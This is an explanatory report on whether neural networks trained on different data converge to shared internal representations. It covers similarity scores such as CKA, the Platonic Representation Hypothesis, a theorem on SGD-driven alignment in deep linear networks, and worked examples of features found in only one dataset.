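# Whether Differences in Training Data Prevent Neural Networks from Learning Shared Representations

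## What it means for two networks to share a representation

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the word "dog", by computing a long series of intermediate numbers. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have compared these numbers across networks and found that separately trained networks often organise their inputs in similar ways, even when they learned from different data. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) found this similarity in the early layers of image classifiers trained on two different photograph collections. More recently, according to Imperial College London's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials*, seven independently developed networks that model the behaviour of atoms were found to organise atomic environments in very similar ways, despite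 differences in design and data.

Some researchers take results like these as a sign that all good networks approach one representation of the world. Whether they can do so depends on the data. Two datasets may each contain something the other lacks, and it is not obvious that networks trained on them can learn the same representation.

### Layers, representations and features

A network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes the numbers from the layer below, multiplies each by an adjustable weight, adds up the results and usually passes the sum through a non-linear function. The result is the neuron's activation. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. When the network processes a photograph, the list of activations in one hidden layer is the network's representation of the photograph at that layer. This list is a vector, so a layer of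 a thousand neurons represents each photograph as a point in a thousand-dimensional space.

A feature is a property of the input that can vary on its own, such as an animal's shape or the colour of its coat. A network encodes a feature when its representation changes as the feature does. Networks often encode features without having a separate neuron for each one.

Training adjusts a network's weights to bring its output closer to a target, the label. The usual method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), does this in small steps computed on random batches of examples. The score that training improves depends on the output, and networks learn "with no explicit constraints on their intermediate representations" (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021, *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*).

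A network's hidden representation can vary a great deal without changing its output. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out how much for a network with one hidden layer and no non-linear functions. Such a network computes W₂W₁x, where the matrix W₁ turns the input x into a hidden representation and W₂ turns that into the output. Take any invertible matrix Q, and replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹. The hidden representation changes from W₁x to QW₁x, but the output stays the same for every input because Q⁻¹ and Q cancel. As an example, Braun and colleagues chose weights that perfectly solve a task about a hierarchy of items while arranging the hidden representations of those items in the shape of an elephant.

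Ordinary training is not expected to produce contrived representations, but if two networks do represent inputs similarly, correct answers alone cannot explain why. Braun and colleagues found further requirements that narrow the possible representations. In the perfect solutions with the smallest weights, the training data completely determine how similar the representations of any two inputs are. A network that must tolerate noise in its weights needs a representation tied to the task, but tolerating noise in the inputs does not require this.

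Some differences between networks' representations remain even after training on identical data. In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four networks on the same images from different random starting weights. The networks' accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of one another. Many neurons in one network had a near-perfect counterpart in another, but some had none. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) reports something similar for networks with two different training histories. After 10,000 updates of common training, their accuracies differed by about a quarter of a percentage point on average, but a score for the trace of those histories in their representations was still clearly above zero. A comparison of networks trained on different datasets therefore means little without a baseline for how much networks differ when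 trained on the same data.

### Perfect alignment

Alignment is the degree to which two networks place the same inputs in the same geometric arrangement. The inputs may also be paired, which means that they come from the same underlying thing, as a photograph and its caption do. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, who prove that certain linear networks align perfectly, define the ideal case through inner products. The inner product of two vectors is what one gets by multiplying them coordinate by coordinate and adding up. It is large when both are long and point the same way, and zero when they stand at right angles. Write A(x) for the representation of x in one network and B(x′) for the representation of its partner x′ in the other. The two layers are perfectly aligned if a single constant c satisfies

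c · ⟨A(x), A(y)⟩ = ⟨B(x′), B(y′)⟩

for every pair of inputs x and y.

Suppose network A has a hidden layer of two neurons. One separates mammals from jellyfish, and the other separates dogs from cats.

| | Network A | A turned by 90° | A with the first neuron doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Cat | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | (2, −1) |
| Jellyfish | (−2, 0) | (0, −2) | (−4, 0) |
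| Inner product, dog and cat | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Inner product, dog and jellyfish | −2 | −2 | −8 |
| Inner product, cat and jellyfish | −2 | −2 | −8 |

The turn changes every coordinate but leaves every inner product the same. The photographs still form the same triangle, so A and its turned copy are perfectly aligned with c = 1. Doubling the activations of both neurons would multiply every inner product by 4, and the alignment would still be perfect because the constant c can account for that factor. Doubling only the first neuron's activations stretches the triangle and changes an inner product from 0 to 3. Multiplying 0 by a constant can't give 3, so the alignment is no longer perfect. In general, perfectly aligned representations differ only by a rotation and a scale factor, with mirror images counted as rotations. Reordering the neurons of a layer is a special case of such a rotation.

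The next layer could undo the stretch as easily as the rotation, by halving one weight, but Kornblith and colleagues give two main reasons to count only the stretch as a difference. First, a score that ignored every invertible linear change could not distinguish between representations once a layer had at least as many neurons as there were inputs to compare, and real layers often do. Second, stretching affects training, because gradient descent learns first along the directions in which the data vary most. Rotation has no such effect in networks with the usual symmetric random starting weights.

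### Scores for partial similarity

Real networks fall short of perfect alignment, so researchers need a scale. The score that Kornblith and colleagues introduced for this purpose is centered kernel alignment, or CKA. Collect the representations of n inputs in a matrix X for one network and Y for the other, with one row per input and one column per neuron, and subtract from each column its mean. Linear CKA is then

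CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1 and equals 1 for perfectly aligned representations.

Suppose a network P has a single neuron that distinguishes mammals from jellyfish but not dogs from cats, with activations 1, 1 and −2. Let X be the activations of network A from the table and Y those of P. The columns already average zero. XᵀX has 6 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its norm is √40, about 6.32. YᵀX is (6, 0), with a squared norm of 36, and YᵀY is 6. The CKA score is therefore 36 / (6.32 × 6), or 0.95, even though A distinguishes dogs from cats and P does not. The score is high because CKA gives more weight to directions with more variance, and the difference between dogs and cats accounts for only a quarter of the variance in A. A network Q that encodes only that difference (1, −1,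 0) scores 0.32 against A. P and Q score exactly 0 against each other, although each encodes something that A also encodes.

The mutual k-nearest-neighbour score measures how often the same inputs are neighbours in two representations, regardless of their exact distances. For each input, it takes the fraction of the k nearest neighbours in one representation that are also among the k nearest in the other, then averages this fraction over all inputs. For example, one network might place four photographs along a line, with the wolf at 0, the dog at 1, the cat at 3 and the jellyfish at 9, while another places the dog at 2 and the rest at the same points. With k = 1, the dog's nearest neighbour is the wolf in the first network and the cat in the second, while the other three photographs keep the same nearest neighbour, so the score is 3/4. With k = 2 the score would be 1, so the result depends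 on k.

*Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014) introduced a different approach, now called stitching. It joins the lower half of one trained network to the upper half of another through a simple trainable layer, with everything else frozen. If the hybrid performs about as well as the originals, the upper half can use the representation from the lower half.

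### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In the best-known claim of universality, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) conjecture that networks trained with different objectives, on different data and even on different kinds of data, are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of things. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and the networks recover the world that casts them. Bansal and colleagues had already described an "Anna Karenina" scenario, in which all successful networks have similar internal representations. The Platonic hypothesis adds a reason for the similarity, which is that the networks are all modelling the same world.

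*Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) explains that strong networks trained on one dataset might resemble each other merely because they have all learned that dataset's quirks. Convergence across datasets is better evidence that they have learned something about the world, and convergence between images and text is better still. Huh and colleagues tested for convergence between images and text by giving pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbourhoods matched those of the vision models. The highest score was 0.16, which with k = 10 means that the two kinds of model shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. Random neighbours among the 1,024 pairs would give about 0.01 for any one pair of layers, so the similarity is real but far from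 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap is noise or a real difference.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" proposes three causes of convergence. The first is the number of tasks, since fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few. A network that only has to tell mammals from jellyfish can ignore the difference between dogs and cats, but one that also has to name the species can't. The second is capacity. If a best representation exists, large networks are more likely to be able to express it, while small ones may learn different approximations. The third is a bias toward simplicity. Greater capacity alone would also allow more odd solutions, but deep networks tend to find simple fits to their data, and the paper hypothesizes that this tendency grows with size.

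None of these causes can supply information that the data leave out. A network that sees only black-and-white photographs cannot learn coat colour, however large its capacity. Huh and colleagues concede that networks with access to "fundamentally different information" cannot converge to the same representation, and their mathematical argument assumes that every observation preserves all the information about the underlying event. For example, no caption fully conveys a total solar eclipse, and it is hard to photograph "I believe in the freedom of speech". The computer scientist Alexei Efros, who doubts the hypothesis, pointed out to Quanta Magazine that the Wikipedia pictures and captions contained very similar information by design.

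### Four ways in which two datasets can differ

Training data can differ in several ways, and these need not have the same effect. For example, two networks might each be trained on their own set of animal photographs.

Two networks can be trained on different samples from the same distribution, such as random halves of a large photo archive. No photograph appears in both halves, but any kind of animal, pose or lighting is about as common in one as in the other. Bansal and colleagues trained networks on disjoint halves of an image collection and could stitch them together at every layer with little loss of accuracy.

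**The same information in a different form.** One network might get photographs and the other their negatives. Every pixel differs, but no information is lost, because a negative can be turned back into the original. Ziyin and Chuang model this case by multiplying the inputs by an invertible matrix. Tjandrasuwita, Ekbote and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Emergence of Multimodal Representation Alignment*, use invertible non-linear transformations and call the difference heterogeneity. Ziyin and Chuang use that word more broadly, to include features found in only one dataset.

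A feature is shared if both datasets contain it and unique if only one does. Suppose one photographer takes colour pictures of animals against a plain studio backdrop, and another photographs the same animals in the wild in black and white. Shape is shared, but only the studio set shows coat colour and only the wild set shows habitat. No transformation of either set will recover the feature it lacks. Whether a unique feature matters depends on the label. Habitat, for example, may help to identify a species but be useless for counting legs. Tjandrasuwita and colleagues use the term more narrowly, calling information unique only if the task needs it.

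**Different labels.** Two networks can be trained on the same photographs with different labels. One might learn to name the species and the other to predict whether the animal is dangerous. In a similar experiment, Bansal and colleagues trained one network to recognize ten classes and another only to separate animals from objects. The first network performed about as well with the lower half of the second as with its own. In self-supervised training, the target comes from the data (a hidden patch of the photograph, for example), so changing the data also changes the labels.

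Real datasets usually mix these differences. A caption has a different form from its photograph, omits most of what the photograph shows, and may add a name or date that the photograph doesn't show. Kornblith and colleagues compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain different photographs and sort them into 10 and 100 classes, respectively. The networks had similar early layers but different later layers, and this comparison alone does not establish whether the photographs or the labels caused the difference.

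## A model in which different data lead to the same representation

Training two networks on the same information in different forms does not guarantee that they will represent their inputs alike. In *Neural Thermodynamics*, Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025) proved that the representations align perfectly in one simplified kind of network. Ziyin and Chuang explain the proof at length and discuss what would break it.

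### The embedded deep linear network

A deep linear network is a chain of weight matrices with no non-linear functions between them. The model embeds such a chain in a larger network by placing a fixed matrix at either end. Its output for an input x is

f(x) = M_out W_D ⋯ W₂ W₁ M_in x.

Training adjusts only the D matrices W₁ to W_D. The fixed matrices M_in and M_out can be any invertible matrices, and they stand for the parts of a real network before and after the layers under study. The two networks may differ in their fixed matrices, depth, width and starting weights.

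Both networks learn from the same underlying examples x, but network A receives Z_A x and network B receives Z_B x, where Z_A and Z_B are invertible matrices. If grey counts as zero, for example, turning a photograph into its negative multiplies every pixel by −1, which is a very simple Z. Both networks have to predict the same label,

y = Vx + ε,

where V is a fixed matrix and ε is random noise that has nothing to do with x. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is the average squared distance between output and label. Since no network can predict the noise, the best possible output is Vx. A network reaches it whenever the product of all its matrices, including its own Z, equals V. This requires hidden layers with at least as many neurons as the rank of V, which is the number of independent directions in which Vx can vary.

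The theorem is that every hidden layer of A is perfectly aligned with every hidden layer of B in the best solutions that SGD favours, in a sense explained below.

### Why low loss does not explain alignment

Take two networks that are perfectly aligned. As in the two-layer networks of Braun and colleagues, one can insert an invertible matrix T and its inverse between the neighbouring matrices Wᵢ and Wᵢ₊₁ of network A without changing the output or the loss. The representation at that point changes from h to T⁻¹h, and the inner product of two inputs changes from h(x)ᵀh(y) to

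h(x)ᵀ (T⁻¹)ᵀ T⁻¹ h(y).

The representation stays aligned only if T acts on it as a rotation, possibly with a change of overall scale. Almost every invertible matrix stretches some directions more than others, so almost all of the infinitely many best solutions are unaligned.

Non-linear networks have a similar freedom. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The neurons were ReLUs, which output zero when their weighted input is negative and pass it on unchanged otherwise. The researchers then altered the weights until the hidden representations of 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants, while the network still assigned every training image to the same class as before.

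Ziyin and Chuang point out that the three causes of convergence proposed in "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" cannot explain convergence in this model. The best solutions all compute the same function, so they are equally simple as functions and require the same capacity, and there is only one task. If networks become aligned, something in training must favour the aligned solutions.

### How SGD breaks the tie

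The gradient is the list of the loss's slopes with respect to each weight. Each training step moves the weights slightly in the direction opposite to the gradient. If the steps were infinitely small and computed on all the data, the weights would follow a smooth path called gradient flow. Real steps have a finite size and use random batches, which pushes the weights off this path in a systematic direction.

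Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, calculated this effect. On average, SGD with step size η and m batches per pass through the data stays close to gradient flow on a modified loss,

L + (η / 4m) · (‖∇L₁‖² + ⋯ + ‖∇Lₘ‖²),

where L is the ordinary loss, Lₖ is the loss on batch k and ∇Lₖ is its gradient. In other words, SGD behaves as if it also penalised large gradients. The calculation covers the average over all orders of the batches in a single pass, and it assumes that η times m is small. Smith and colleagues call this an "extreme approximation", because real training runs have many batches per pass.

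Ziyin and Chuang take the penalty as given and let its strength shrink towards zero. It then cannot compete with the loss, but it can still break ties. Among all the solutions with the lowest loss, it favours those with the smallest average squared gradient. (The gradients for single examples do not vanish at these solutions, because the noise in the labels still produces errors.)

To see how the penalty separates solutions with equal loss, multiply Wᵢ by a number s and divide Wᵢ₊₁ by s. The output does not change. However, the gradient for Wᵢ contains Wᵢ₊₁ as a factor, so it shrinks by s, and the gradient for Wᵢ₊₁ grows by s. If the squared gradients of the two matrices averaged a and b before, together they now contribute

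a/s² + bs²

to the penalty. This sum is large when s is very small or very large, and smallest where the two terms are equal. With a = 16 and b = 1, the best s is 2, which lowers the sum from 17 to 8.

The same reasoning applies to a stretch along any direction in the hidden layer. Among solutions that differ only by such a stretch, exactly one minimizes the penalty, so the penalty removes the stretches, which spoil alignment. Rotations do not change the penalty, because they leave the lengths of the gradients unchanged, but they do not spoil alignment either.

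### The representation that results

To find the favoured solution, consider one hidden layer and write its representation as h = Fx, where F combines everything up to that layer, including Z and M_in. Write K for everything after it, so that the output is Kh. At a best solution, KF = V. During training, a procedure called backpropagation carries the prediction error back through the network, and the error signal that reaches the hidden layer is Kᵀε, apart from a constant factor. When the penalty is at its lowest, the two matrices on either side of the layer satisfy

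F Σ_x Fᵀ = k · Kᵀ Σ_ε K,

where k is a positive number, Σ_x is the average of xxᵀ and Σ_ε is the average of εεᵀ. The left side describes how strongly the activations vary in each direction of the hidden space, and the right side describes the same for the error signals (up to the factor k). The condition therefore requires the activations and the error signals to vary in the same directions and in the same proportions.

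The squared gradient for a weight matrix is the squared length of an error signal times the squared length of a set of activations. Deriving the condition above requires replacing the average of this product with the product of the averages. This is valid because the residual, the part of the label that the prediction leaves unexplained, is pure noise here and independent of the input.

There are now two equations for F and K, and Z appears in neither, except as a part of F. Both networks have to solve the same equations. The solution uses the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a rotation, then a stretch along perpendicular axes, then another rotation. The stretching factors are the singular values, and the axes in the input space are the right singular vectors. Apply this decomposition to the matrix

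√Σ_ε V √Σ_x,

and put its singular values on the diagonal of a matrix S and its right singular vectors in the rows of a matrix E. The hidden representation is then

h(x) = c R √S E Σ_x^(−1/2) x,

where R is a rotation and c is a number. Z, M_in, M_out, the depth of the network and the position of the layer can affect only R and c, and perfect alignment allows for both.

Suppose x consists of an animal's body length and the brightness of its coat, which are uncorrelated and each have mean 0 and variance 1. The label has two components, four times the length and the brightness, each with independent noise of variance 1 added. Network A receives x unchanged. Network B receives the same length, but its brightness is measured in units a tenth as large, so the brightness values are ten times greater. Each network has one hidden layer of two neurons, and M_in and M_out have no effect.

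The singular values are 4 and 1, so the favoured representation is (2 × length, 1 × brightness), up to rotation and scale. Network A produces it by multiplying its inputs by 2 and 1. The first layer of network B multiplies its inputs by 2 and 0.1, which undoes the change of units. It also multiplies both by a further factor of about 2.7, because the larger inputs shift the balance between the gradients. All of B's inner products are therefore about 7.1 times those of A, and the constant in the definition of alignment absorbs this factor.

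In deeper networks, too, the first trainable matrix converts the inputs to the common form. The last matrix produces the output, and those in between only rotate and rescale the representation. This explains why any layer can align with any other, but it also means the middle layers contribute very little to the computation.

A network with too few neurons can keep only the largest singular values. For a single hidden neuron in the example, a formula from Ziyin, Xu and Chuang gives an alignment of √(16/17), or about 0.97. This is only a rough estimate because such a network ignores the brightness, which makes its residual depend on the input.

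### Experiments with transformed digits and vision transformers

Ziyin, Xu and Chuang tested the prediction on MNIST by independently training two networks, each with six layers and 128 neurons per hidden layer. One network received the ordinary digits. For the other, they multiplied every image by a random matrix, which scrambles the pixels beyond recognition but is almost certain to be invertible. They measured alignment as the cosine similarity between the two networks' inner products, averaged over the test images. Unlike CKA, this score does not subtract the mean activations first. They report perfect alignment for every pair of layers, but much weaker alignment between the layers and the raw images. They obtained the same result with a linear network and with one using tanh, an S-shaped non-linear function.

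The result supports the theorem's prediction, but it is weaker evidence for the proposed cause, because the experiment used Adam instead of plain SGD. Adam is a popular variant of SGD that adapts the step size for each weight. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (Cattaneo, 2023) reports that Adam's implicit term involves the sum of the absolute slopes instead of their squares, and that it typically makes this sum harder to reduce. The MNIST networks may therefore have aligned because of something other than the penalty in the proof.

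Smaller experiments give better evidence about the cause. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang trained pairs of two-layer networks to reproduce the outputs of a third network on random data, again transforming the inputs to one network in each pair. They used both SGD and Adam, and varied the batch size and the weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Alignment did not depend on the batch size, but it disappeared when the weight decay was strong. During training with SGD and no weight decay, the rise in alignment tracked the fall in the squared gradient more closely than it tracked the fall in the loss, as one would expect if the gradient penalty were responsible.

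Ziyin, Xu and Chuang also compared two vision transformers, networks that process an image as a sequence of patches. One had 86 million parameters and the other was several times larger. On 300 photographs from the image collection ImageNet, the CKA scores between their layers were clearly positive, and higher in the later layers than in the first ones. Layers of the same network were slightly more alike than layers of different networks. This comparison has little bearing on differences in data, because they describe both networks as pretrained on ImageNet.

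### What the theorem assumes about the data

The theorem allows the two datasets to look entirely different, but only within these limits:

- The inputs of each network are an invertible linear transformation of the same x, so neither dataset contains information that the other lacks.
- Both networks learn the same labels, with the same V and the same noise.
- The label is a linear function of x plus noise, so the residual of a fully trained network is independent of the input.
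- The noise affects the label in every direction.

A feature found in only one dataset violates the first condition, and a transformation of the labels violates the second. But the two networks don't have to be trained on the same examples, because the solution depends on the data only through V, Σ_x and Σ_ε, and two large samples from the same distribution would have nearly the same values of all three.

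The condition on the noise matters because a network could fit noiseless labels exactly. Its gradients would then all be zero at each of the best solutions, so the penalty would be the same for all of them. Smith and colleagues likewise note that the modified loss has the same global minima as the ordinary loss when the network can fit all its training data.

In *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that this limit is irrelevant for large language models, which train on far more text than they could fit exactly. They add that the selection can take place before the fit is complete. Both points are reasonable, but neither applies to a large network that has memorised a small dataset, unless the selection took place before the network finished memorising.

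### Failures that have nothing to do with the data

Even if the data meet every condition, the training procedure can prevent alignment. Weight decay is probably the most important case in practice. It favours solutions with small weights, which balances the sizes of the weight matrices instead of their gradients. In the example above, network A would still learn (2 × length, 1 × brightness), but network B would learn (2 × length, 3.2 × brightness) because it would split the correction for the change of units evenly between its two layers. The CKA score between the two representations would be 0.59.

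This is consistent with Braun and colleagues' finding that the smallest-weight solutions have a unique representational geometry, because that geometry is unique only for a given dataset and depends on the form of the inputs. Weight decay can therefore turn a harmless difference between two datasets into a difference between representations. When training combines weight decay with SGD's penalty, the result lies somewhere between the solutions that each would produce alone.

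Braun and colleagues also found that the linear networks that best tolerate noise in their weights are those that minimise the combined size of the hidden representations and the output weights. For a two-layer network with equally strong noise in every part of the label, the gradient penalty reduces to the same two quantities with different weightings, which change only the scale of the representation. Their finding and the theorem, which rest on separate arguments, therefore give the same geometry, and in both cases it does not depend on Z.

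Infinitely small steps also prevent alignment. Under gradient flow, the difference Wᵢ₊₁ᵀWᵢ₊₁ − WᵢWᵢᵀ never changes, so the final weights depend on the starting weights, and two networks that start differently will generally end up unaligned. The theorem also lets the step size approach zero, but only after training with a finite step size has run to its end, however long that takes. Gradient flow shrinks the step first, so the penalty never has an effect.

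How quickly the penalty acts depends on the step size divided by the batch size. Ziyin, Li and colleagues found that when this ratio is small, the weights start to move towards the balanced solution only after the loss has reached a minimum. If training stops at that point, the network may be highly accurate but still unaligned.

Training can also stall at a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss could still fall in some direction. In a deep linear network, the saddle points correspond to solutions that have learned only some of the directions in V. A network stuck at one of them can be only partly aligned with a fully trained network. The noise of SGD may not free it, since *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) cites an earlier result that this noise does not allow jumps from lower-rank to higher-rank weight matrices. The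 problem is not limited to linear networks. *Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems* (Ziyin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that neural networks often converge to saddle points.

The last obstacle is the edge of stability. SGD cannot settle where the curvature of the loss exceeds roughly 2 divided by the step size, because each step overshoots the minimum. The aligned representation is the same for every Z, but the curvature of the loss around it depends on Z. In the example, the change of units makes the total curvature at the aligned solution about seven times greater for network B than for network A. If Z stretches the data enough, the aligned solution may be too sharp for SGD to reach.

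### How far a linear model can be trusted

The theorem describes the lowest points of a modified loss, but does not prove that SGD reaches them. Ziyin and Chuang acknowledge that the proof does not rely on the learning dynamics, and suggest that the 2024 work on noise could provide the missing part. In that work, Ziyin, Li and colleagues showed that the noise of SGD pushes the weights along each family of equally good solutions towards a single balanced point, regardless of where they started. They treat SGD as a continuous random process, but also prove a similar result for discrete steps.

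The larger question is whether the argument holds for non-linear networks. Ziyin and Chuang defend the linear model as a guide to how networks learn, but concede that it may be a poor guide to what they can express or how well they generalise. Some experiments support them. Ziyin, Li and colleagues trained two-layer tanh networks to reproduce inputs of 40 random numbers, using noisy targets. The representations matched the linear prediction well when the networks were trained with SGD, but were completely different with full-batch gradient descent. The same pattern appeared with ReLUs and two other non-linear functions.

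The proof itself does not extend to nonlinear networks, though. It relies on being able to stretch a hidden layer in any direction and undo the stretch in the next layer. A ReLU network allows much less freedom. One can scale up the weights into a neuron and scale down the weights out of it, but one can't in general mix neurons without changing the output. The penalty then balances the gradients on the two sides of each neuron, a far weaker condition than the one that fixes the representation in a linear network. A tanh neuron does not allow even this rescaling. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang call the restriction to exact symmetries a major limitation of their theory, so the alignment of their tanh networks on MNIST still lacks a proof.

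*SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues, 2026) proves that ReLU networks can reach a common representation in another way. The theorem covers two-layer networks that learn a linear function from noise-free labels. With four or more hidden neurons, there are infinitely many exact fits in which the neurons point in different directions, and SGD would stay at any of them once it got there. But if the starting weights are small enough, SGD turns every neuron to point almost exactly along the direction that determines the label, or opposite to it. This happens early in training, while the output is still close to zero and the labels dominate the gradient.

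The starting weights still determine how much each neuron contributes, but this matters little for alignment as defined here. Neurons that point the same way have proportional activations, so dividing their contribution differently among them only rotates the representation. The result is therefore encouraging, but it covers only one very simple task, and only inputs that vary equally in all directions. It does not show what would happen if the two networks received their inputs in different forms.

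The differences in form that the theorem allows are also unusually easy to undo. Any network whose first layer connects every input to every neuron can cancel an invertible matrix with that layer alone, even if the rest of the network is non-linear. By contrast, no single matrix turns a caption into a photograph. Ziyin and Chuang suggest that the fixed matrix M_in could approximate a non-linear module for inputs close to some average, but they leave open how far truly non-linear layers can replace the fixed matrices.

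## Features found in only one dataset, and the condition on the labels

A network's first layer can undo a change in the form of its inputs, but no layer can restore a feature missing from its dataset. Suppose network A receives x + z_A and network B receives x + z_B, where x is the shared features and z_A and z_B are the unique ones. Ziyin and Chuang write that the representations will then not be universal "as long as the labels do not depend only on" x. They assert this in one sentence, calling it obvious and giving no proof, though they note that it agrees with the findings of Tjandrasuwita and colleagues.

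Strictly, the sentence covers only labels that depend on the unique features. A reader might also infer that unique features do no harm when the labels depend on x alone. Whether that is true depends largely on what the plus sign means. A unique feature could occupy its own part of the input, as the background of a photograph does, or it could overlap the shared feature, as traffic noise overlaps a recorded voice.

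The calculations below cover both possibilities by applying the theorem's equations to very small examples. They are original to this report, not taken from Ziyin and Chuang's paper. Features and noise are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1 unless stated otherwise, and CKA compares the two networks on paired inputs.

### Unique features with their own place in the input

Let x be an animal's body length, which both datasets show. Only A's studio photographs show how dark the coat is (z_A), and only B's photographs from the wild show how open the habitat is (z_B). Network A receives the pair (x, z_A) and network B receives (x, z_B). Both have to predict the animal's weight, which depends on its length, and how warm it gets in the sun, which depends on coat and habitat:

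y₁ = x + noise

y₂ = c(z_A + z_B) + noise

The number c, which is zero or positive, sets how much the labels depend on the unique features.

Network A can do no better than to predict x for the first label and c·z_A for the second. The habitat's contribution, c·z_B, is unpredictable from A's photographs, so for A it is simply more noise, and the residual of the second label has variance 1 + c² instead of 1. This residual is independent of A's input, as the theorem requires, so its equations apply to each network separately. The matrix √Σ_ε V √Σ_x is diagonal, with entries 1 and s = c√(1 + c²), and the representations that SGD's gradient penalty favours are

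h_A = (x, √s · z_A) and h_B = (x, √s · z_B),

up to rotation and scale.

Only the first coordinate varies in step between the two networks. With many paired inputs, the numerator of CKA therefore comes to 1. Within each network, the coordinates have variances 1 and s, which gives a norm of √(1 + s²). Hence

CKA = 1 / (1 + s²) = 1 / (1 + c²(1 + c²)).

The middle column of the table shows this score. The right-hand column shows the score for a variant in which the networks learn a single label, x + c(z_A + z_B) + noise. Each network then needs only one direction, x + c·z_A or x + c·z_B, and CKA is 1/(1 + c²)².

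| Weight c of the unique features | CKA with two separate labels | CKA with one combined label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

When c is zero, the unique features disappear from both representations and the alignment is perfect, even though each dataset still contains features that the other lacks. The label condition works as hoped in this case. For any other c, the alignment is imperfect, but a slight dependence on the unique features barely reduces it.

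Habitat affects A's representation even though A's inputs don't include it. If the second label didn't depend on habitat, s would equal c. Habitat adds to A's prediction errors on the second label, and the favoured solution matches the activations to the error signals, so A gives the coat more weight. With c = 1, the coat accounts for 1.41 times as much variance as body length.

The score also depends on how many features the datasets share. With k shared features, each with its own label, and m unique features in each dataset, CKA becomes k/(k + m·s²). When c = 1, CKA is 0.83 with ten shared features and one unique feature per dataset, compared with 0.33 with one shared and one unique. Two networks can therefore have a high score even if each encodes something that the other can't.

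### Unique features that overlap with the shared one

Suppose two people record the same voice, one beside a road and the other in a busy kitchen. Network A receives the single number x + z_A and network B receives x + z_B, where x is the voice and z_A and z_B are the background sounds, each with variance τ. The label is x + noise, so it depends only on the shared feature.

Neither network can isolate the voice. A's best linear prediction is (x + z_A)/(1 + τ), which still contains the traffic. Since the input is one number, every hidden layer of a linear network can only multiply it by fixed weights. The choice among equally good solutions, which mattered so much in the theorem, makes no difference here. The representations are copies of x + z_A and x + z_B, and

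CKA = 1 / (1 + τ)².

If the background is as strong as the voice (τ = 1), the score is 0.25. Even a background with a tenth of the voice's variance lowers it to 0.83. The formula is the same as for the combined label above, with τ in place of c², but here the recording, not the label, mixes the features together.

Non-linear layers do not help if the sounds are Gaussian. No function of x + z_A can then correlate with a function of x + z_B more strongly than the two sums correlate with each other, so 1/(1 + τ)² is an upper limit on linear CKA for any pair of networks. With other distributions, a non-linear network may do better. For example, if x is always −1 or 1 and the background stays between those values, the sign of the sum gives x exactly.

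A second microphone would help even a linear network. If it picks up the same voice but twice as much traffic, A receives x + z_A and x + 2z_A. Doubling the first recording and subtracting the second leaves x. The two recordings are an invertible transformation of (x, z_A), so this reduces to the case of separate features, and the alignment can be perfect.

It is tempting to treat an overlapping feature as ordinary noise that more data would average away. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, studied a kind of noise for which this is true. They trained pairs of two-layer linear networks on independent samples from one source, with independent noise in the labels. When the number of examples is α times the number of inputs and α is greater than 1, the correlation between the two learned representations is

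SNR / (SNR + 1/(α − 1)),

where SNR is the ratio of signal to noise. With a ratio of 1, the correlation is 0.5 for α = 2 and 0.91 for α = 11, and it tends to 1 as the data grow. (It is lowest where the number of examples equals the number of inputs, at which point the networks can only just fit the noise.) The noise in this experiment disturbs what the networks learn, but is absent from the inputs on which they are compared. The traffic is present in every recording, including the ones used for the comparison, so no amount of training data removes it.

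### A condition on the best predictions

Labels that depend only on x are thus neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for perfect alignment. Suppose coats are white or dark and habitats are snow or forest, all four combinations are equally common, and the second label records whether the animal is camouflaged. This label depends entirely on the two unique features. But a white animal is as likely to live in forest as in snow, and so is a dark one, so neither coat colour nor habitat alone helps predict camouflage. The label is therefore independent of each network's input. If the networks also learn body length as before, the theorem's equations imply that both represent body length alone, and the alignment is perfect.

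Perfect alignment requires the best predictions from A's data and B's data to be the same function of the shared features. If the labels depend only on x, this holds when the network can separate x from the unique features. If the labels also depend on unique features, it holds only in special cases such as camouflage, where each unique feature is useless without the other.

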